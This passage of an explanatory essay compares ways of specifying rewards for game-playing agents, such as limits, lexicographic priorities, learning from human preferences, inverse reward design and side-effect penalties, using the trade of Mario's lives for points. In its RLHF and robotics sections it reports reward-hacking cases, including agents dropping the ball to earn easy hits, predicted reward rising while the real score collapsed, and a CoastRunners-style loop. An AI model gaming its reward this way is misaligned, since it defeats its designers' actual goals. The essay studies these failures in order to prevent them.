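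### Limits and strict priorities

With a limit, the agent looks for the sequence of actions *a* that solves this problem:

maximise S(a) subject to D(a) ≤ d

S(a) is the number of points within the lookahead, D(a) is the number of lives lost, and d is the largest loss the designer accepts. With a strict priority, the agent uses the lexicographic ordering ⟨lives left, points⟩, which compares points only when lives left are equal.

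In the coin example with a 13-second lookahead, walking brings 50 points and keeps all three lives, while dying brings 100 points and leaves two. The rules choose as follows:

| Rule | Choice |
|---|---|
| Most points | dying |
| Most points with no life lost | walking |
| Most points with at most one life lost | dying |
| Lives first, then points | walking |
| Points first, then lives | dying |
| Most lives among moves within 50 points of the best | walking |

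Ranking lives second to score only breaks ties, so the agent keeps a life when doing so loses no points but still gives one up for any gain in score. The last rule is a compromise that gives up at most 50 points per decision to keep a life.

A limit that covers the whole game works badly with a short lookahead. If the designer allows one lost life per game, the agent will sacrifice that life for 50 extra points, even if it could have gained 500 by waiting a minute.

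Limits and priorities also differ when every sequence the search has found includes a death. A limit of zero deaths rules out all of them, so the designer has to decide separately what the agent should do, while a priority ordering still picks the sequence with the fewest deaths. But an agent that ranks lives left above points will prefer one extra life to any number of points. If extra lives keep reappearing somewhere, it may stay there indefinitely, like the CoastRunners boat in its lagoon. Ranking by lives lost instead avoids this problem.

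Giving lives strict priority over distance can prevent all progress. At a pit that the search can't cross, this ordering keeps Mario at the edge, just as a large death penalty does. When the clock has almost run out, every action sequence within the lookahead contains a death. They all tie on lives, so the search chooses by distance and Mario jumps as far as he can.

The problem gets worse when the game involves chance. Suppose the agent has three lives and the way to the coins leads past an enemy that kills the character 1% of the time. Walking leaves 2.99 lives on average and standing still leaves 3, so the agent stands still no matter how many coins there are.

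Some slack solves this. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2022) defines the choice in stages. Start with all policies and keep each policy π for which

(best average result on the first objective) − (average result of π) ≤ ε

One correction is to rank the objectives, with lives ahead of points. The agent keeps only the policies whose expected lives are within a slack ε of the best, then filters the remaining policies the same way on the next objective. With a slack of 0.05 lives, walking stays in (2.99 is within 0.05 of 3) and dying is ruled out. Walking is then chosen over standing still because it scores more points. The slack is defined for a whole policy, so it allows about five such encounters per game. A search that applies the slack afresh at every decision has no limit on the total loss, and would lose about one life over a hundred encounters.

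Strict priorities are harder to use with trained controllers than with a search that compares complete sequences, which can apply the ordering directly. Tercan and Prabhu (2024), in *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning*, report that the few earlier methods had no guarantees and sometimes failed to reach the goal. The guarantees are missing because the Bellman equation, which most learning methods use to calculate the value of a position from the value of the next one, doesn't apply to these problems. The closest evidence from video games is Bandres and colleagues' penalty of 500,000, which had mixed results.

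### More search

A designer who only wants points can keep the score unchanged and improve the search, which is mostly what Murphy proposed. In Dittadi and colleagues' Atari tests, extra thinking time helped more than risk aversion in some games and far less in others.

Murphy's idea of backtracking repeatedly from bad positions works only if the program can detect them. When the score ignores lives, a character who has just died and reappeared beside some coins is in a position that scores well, so the program doesn't backtrack. The designer could instead make the program return to an earlier saved state whenever the life counter falls. That would probably save many lives, but it amounts to a limit of zero on lost lives. It also needs a rule for giving up, since the program would otherwise retry forever at a pit it can't cross.

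Better search can't help when the designer values lives for their own sake. In the earlier game where each life can be exchanged for 100 points, the agent can finish with 800 points and three lives, 900 and two, or 1,000 and one. If the designer values each remaining life at 200 points, these outcomes are worth 1,400, 1,300 and 1,200. A perfect search for points picks the last, which is the worst. A search too weak to find the exchanges might finish with the first.

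### Learning the score from people

Learnfun can't learn that deaths are bad from a recording that includes some, because it treats everything in the recording as progress. To learn this, a program needs some sign of which parts of the play were good and which were bad.

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, got this information by showing people pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long, and asking which was better. A neural network learned to assign a reward to each moment so that the totals predicted the answers:

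P(clip 1 preferred) = e<sup>R₁</sup> / (e<sup>R₁</sup> + e<sup>R₂</sup>)

R₁ and R₂ are the total predicted rewards of the two clips. If the totals are equal, the predicted chance that a person prefers the first clip is 50%. If R₁ is higher by 3, the chance is 95%. While an agent learned to maximise the predicted reward, people compared clips of its latest play. The method later became popular as reinforcement learning from human feedback.

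The researchers collected about 5,500 human comparisons for each of seven Atari games. They blacked out the score on the screen and didn't tell the agent when it lost a life, so it could learn the goal only from the comparisons. The agent learned a good deal in most of the games, but with human comparisons it never got past the first level of Q\*bert.

For these comparisons, the researchers told the contractors that a clip showing a death was "definitely bad", and that they should ignore how many lives the agent had left. The learned reward could therefore penalize each death, much as Kauten's formula does, but there was no basis in the comparisons for valuing the last life more than the first.

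People's judgement can make up for a short lookahead as well as for an omitted objective. Someone who has played the game recognises a death as bad within a second, even if it won't lower the score for another two minutes. But comparing clips doesn't show how bad it is. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, point out that a choice between rewards of 10 and 11 produces the same answer as one between 10 and 100. In the coin example, the program's decision should depend on whether a life is worth more than 50 points. A clip of 1.7 seconds, the length used in the Atari experiments, has room for only 17 points' worth of coins, so no single comparison can show whether it is.

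Ibarz and colleagues added recordings of expert play. One version also paired clips from the recordings with clips of the agent's early play and automatically marked the expert's clips as better. This could teach a program that deaths are bad even if the expert never dies, because the agent's early play presumably includes many deaths. The automatic comparisons helped in three games that are hard to explore but hurt performance in Breakout, where the recorded play was poor.

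Human comparisons also introduced new faults. In Montezuma's Revenge, people marked deaths as bad, although the game doesn't subtract points for them, and the agent became passive. In Breakout and Pong, people cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so the agent could sometimes get more reward by dropping the ball and getting an easy hit when play restarted. A dropped ball costs a life in Breakout, so the learned reward created the same incentive to lose a life as the quick respawn in Bubble Bobble.

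In Seaquest, with comparisons that a computer generated from the game's points, the agent never learned to come up for air. The comparisons included a small penalty for the end of a game, but the agent gained more by staying down and shooting. It scored about 500 points, against 12,400 for a similar agent trained on the points themselves. (That agent saw the reward at every step, while the comparisons covered less than 1% of play.)

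Asking people to keep comparing examples of the agent's play throughout training helps. When Christiano and colleagues used only comparisons from the start of training, the Pong agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points without trying to score any, which led to endless volleys. Ibarz and colleagues trained new agents on finished reward models without further comparisons. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the predicted reward rose while the real score collapsed. They found no lasting exploitation of this kind when the comparisons continued.

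Many comparisons aren't enough if they all cover similar situations. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) trained reward models for three simulated robot tasks on about 52,000 comparisons each. The models predicted at least 92% of new comparisons correctly, but robots that maximised the learned rewards did badly. A robot meant to scratch a person's itch succeeded 1% of the time, compared with 97% for one trained on the true reward. In a feeding task, nearly all the examples showed the spoon in front of the person's face, and the learned reward kept rising as the spoon moved past the mouth and behind the head. A reward model for a game could go wrong in the same way if no clip showed a life traded for many points.

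### Treating the written score as evidence

In *Inverse Reward Design* (2017), Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues suggest that an agent should treat the written score as evidence of what the designer wants. Designers write a score with certain test levels in mind and keep it if the agent plays well there, so the score is poor evidence about anything those levels don't contain.

Their model assumes that a designer is more likely to write a score that leads to good behaviour on the test levels:

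P(written score | intended objective) ∝ e<sup>βV</sup>

V is the value, under the intended objective, of the play that the score produces on the test levels. The constant β expresses how reliably the designer chooses a good score. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each intended objective given the score the designer wrote. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) explains that the agent has to know which other scores the designer could have written and how it would have behaved under each.

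Suppose the only test level has no pits or enemies. One route through it brings 100 points and the other brings none. The designer could have written any of these three scores, and could also have intended any of them:

- **A:** points
- **B:** points minus 200 for each lost life
- **C:** minus points, for someone who wants the coins left alone

The designer wrote score A. Let β be 0.05 and let all three intentions be equally likely beforehand. The agent takes the route with the coins under scores A and B, and the other route under C.

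| Intended objective | βV if the designer writes A, B or C | Probability of writing A | Probability of this intention, given A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5, 5, 0 | 49.8% | 49.7% |
| B | 5, 5, 0 | 49.8% | 49.7% |
| C | −5, −5, 0 | 0.7% | 0.7% |

The written score practically rules out C, but it can't separate A from B, because nobody can die on the test level.

When the agent in the coin example reaches the pit, walking is worth 50 under both A and B, while dying is worth 100 under A and −100 under B. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' agent draws a sample of likely objectives and picks the plan with the best worst case. If the sample contains A and B but not C, the agent walks.

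The agent must plan for the worst case here. Suppose there is a fourth possible intention, D, which adds 200 points for each lost life. The test level can't rule out even this absurd intention. Dying is worth 300 under D, so its average over A, B and D is 100, and an agent that goes by averages jumps into the pit. The worst case is still −100, so an agent that plans for it stays out.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the idea in Lavaland, a grid of dirt and grass that a robot crosses to reach a target. The designer's score favours dirt over grass and leaves out lava, because the training map has none. The test maps are 5% lava. Robots that optimised the score as written often drove through lava. Robots that used inverse reward design did so less often, even when no sensor reading specifically identified lava, but they did worse when the score relied on a classifier that sorted every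 cell into one of the known types of ground.

The method has drawbacks. An agent that avoids whatever was missing from the tests also avoids good things, such as a mushroom that gives an extra life. The worst case also depends on where zero is set for each feature, since adding the same amount to a feature in every outcome can change the agent's choice. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried three reference points, and the average of the features seen in training worked best. The true objective, or something close to it, must also be among the candidates.

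One could apply inverse reward design to an NES game by treating every byte of the console's memory as something the designer may care about, including bytes that never change in the recording, which learnfun gives no weight. This would protect the life counter, but also hundreds of meaningless bytes, and Mario could hardly enter a new screen without changing some of them.

More varied test levels would help narrow down the objective the designer intends. In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018), the designer writes a separate score for each of several environments, and the method combines the scores as evidence about one objective. A designer who writes a score just for a level full of pits is more likely to notice the agent's deaths.

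### Penalising side effects in general

Lava in that experiment is a side effect that the designer didn't foresee. A designer can also subtract points for side effects of any kind:

total = S(a) − λ × (difference between the outcome and a baseline)

The baseline might be the starting state, or the state that would have resulted if the agent had done nothing. Amodei and colleagues discuss penalties like this in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*.

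In the gridworld with the box, the detour earned only 2 points less than the direct route, so a penalty of more than 2 points for getting the box stuck would give the detour the higher score. A more general penalty could count the arrangements of the world that the agent can no longer bring about. When the box is stuck, these include every arrangement with the box somewhere else.

This is harder to get right in a game where the agent is supposed to change things. Suppose each coin in the coin example is worth 10 points and doesn't come back, and the agent loses λ points for every permanent change. If the agent walks, it takes 5 coins and so makes 5 permanent changes, while if it dies, it takes 10 coins and loses one life, which makes 11.

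| λ | Walking (50 − 5λ) | Dying (100 − 11λ) | Standing still | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25 | 45 | 0 | dying |
| 9 | 5 | 1 | 0 | walking |
| 12 | −10 | −32 | 0 | standing still |

The agent walks only if λ is between about 8.3 and 10. The range is narrow because the penalty gives a life and a coin the same weight. The designer could give lives a larger weight, but would first have to recognize that lives matter.

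The choice of baseline causes further problems. If the agent compares everything with the start of the level, it loses points for changes it didn't cause, such as enemies walking about, and may try to stop them. Comparing with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing avoids this, but a Mario who does nothing loses a life when the clock runs out. If the comparison extends that far, the baseline also includes a lost life, so jumping into the pit no longer counts as a difference. Penalising only changes that can't be undone would penalise moving forward, because the screen in Super Mario Bros. never scrolls back to the left and the part of the level behind it can't be reached again.

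### Listing the objectives first

A designer can also try to find the missing objective before writing the score, but this is easy to get wrong even in simple tasks. Krakovna and colleagues note that the Lego score would also have needed to require that the red block's top face be above its bottom face and that the bottom face line up with the top of the blue block.

Shi and Knox (2026), in *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, propose a procedure for people who aren't experts:

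1. List the objectives of the task and ask why each one matters, until the answers stop producing more basic objectives. For a car journey, "avoid traffic" and "avoid construction" both become "minimise time".
2. Find something measurable for each basic objective, such as the length of the trip in seconds.
3. Draw a graph of which measurements affect which others, and choose the cheapest set that covers everything. A measurement is covered if it is in the set or if all its direct causes are covered.
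4. Set the weights by asking someone to choose between invented outcomes.

For Mario, the first step might start with the goals listed in the paper on behaviour trees: reaching the end, collecting coins, moving fast and getting a high score. Asking why these matter doesn't obviously lead to lives. Someone has to add "don't fall into pits" to the list first, and asking why that matters soon leads to lives. Further questions may lead to the time a player spends replaying a section, which Juul considers the real loss. The designer would then have to decide whether that reason applies to a program at all.

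In the third step, the designer can either count lost lives, which takes one byte of memory, or measure their three direct causes in Super Mario Bros.: enemies, pits and the clock. Counting lives is easier, and it is also safer if the designer has forgotten a cause.

The questions in the fourth step can be about trades that nobody has seen in play, which avoids a weakness of short clips. Suppose a life is worth somewhere between 0 and 1,000 points. The designer first chooses between a life and 500 points, then between a life and either 250 or 750 points, depending on the first answer, and so on. Ten answers narrow the range to about one point. The number of questions grows only slightly faster than the number of objectives. However, each answer permanently rules out part of the range, so a single careless answer can exclude the correct value.

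Shi and Knox report no experiment or trial with users. The closest test is of a related method, which Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026) describe in *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*. One language model plays a person with a stake in the task and another plays a facilitator. They discuss the task and produce a short list of measurable features. The method then sets each feature's weight from choices between imagined outcomes.

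They tested it on the pandemic, insulin and traffic simulators that Pan and colleagues had used, and measured how closely the resulting reward's ranking of 500 runs matched the true reward's ranking, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. In the insulin task with health risk as the priority, a language model that wrote the reward directly from a realistic description of the goals scored 0.27, while the new method scored 0.85 with the same description. The new method also did better in most of the other comparisons, but worse in one of the traffic tasks. Each figure is an average of only three trials.

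This is encouraging, but no people took part. The choices came from the true reward or from a language model, and the goal descriptions came from a model with information about the true reward. A real designer who forgets about lives would leave them out of the description too. The method might still find them, because the language models also get a list of everything the agent can observe, where "lives remaining" would stand out. None of the three simulators is a video game, so nobody has tested this.

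### Which remedies work for an objective nobody thought of?

The remedies differ in whether the designer must already know that lives are missing:

| Remedy | Must the designer think of lives? | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Limit or strict priority | Yes | A sensible limit or some slack |
| Better search | No | Lives must be worth points later |
| Comparisons of clips | No, but the judges must care about deaths | Clips that show deaths and the trades that lead to them |
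| Inverse reward design | No | Lives, or something that reveals them, among the candidate features |
| Side-effect penalty | No | A suitable baseline and weight |
| Listing objectives | Not at first | Questions that bring lives to mind |

Having people compare clips of play comes closest to revealing a forgotten objective, because a person watching Mario fall into a pit will probably object without any instructions. The fall has to happen and be seen first, but it does little harm in an emulator.

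Inverse reward design and side-effect penalties can work before the first death, but they also make the agent cautious about everything else, because neither includes any information that a life matters more than a coin or an unused byte. If the agent becomes too cautious to play, the designer has to specify which changes are harmless, and that list is probably longer than the list of things that matter.
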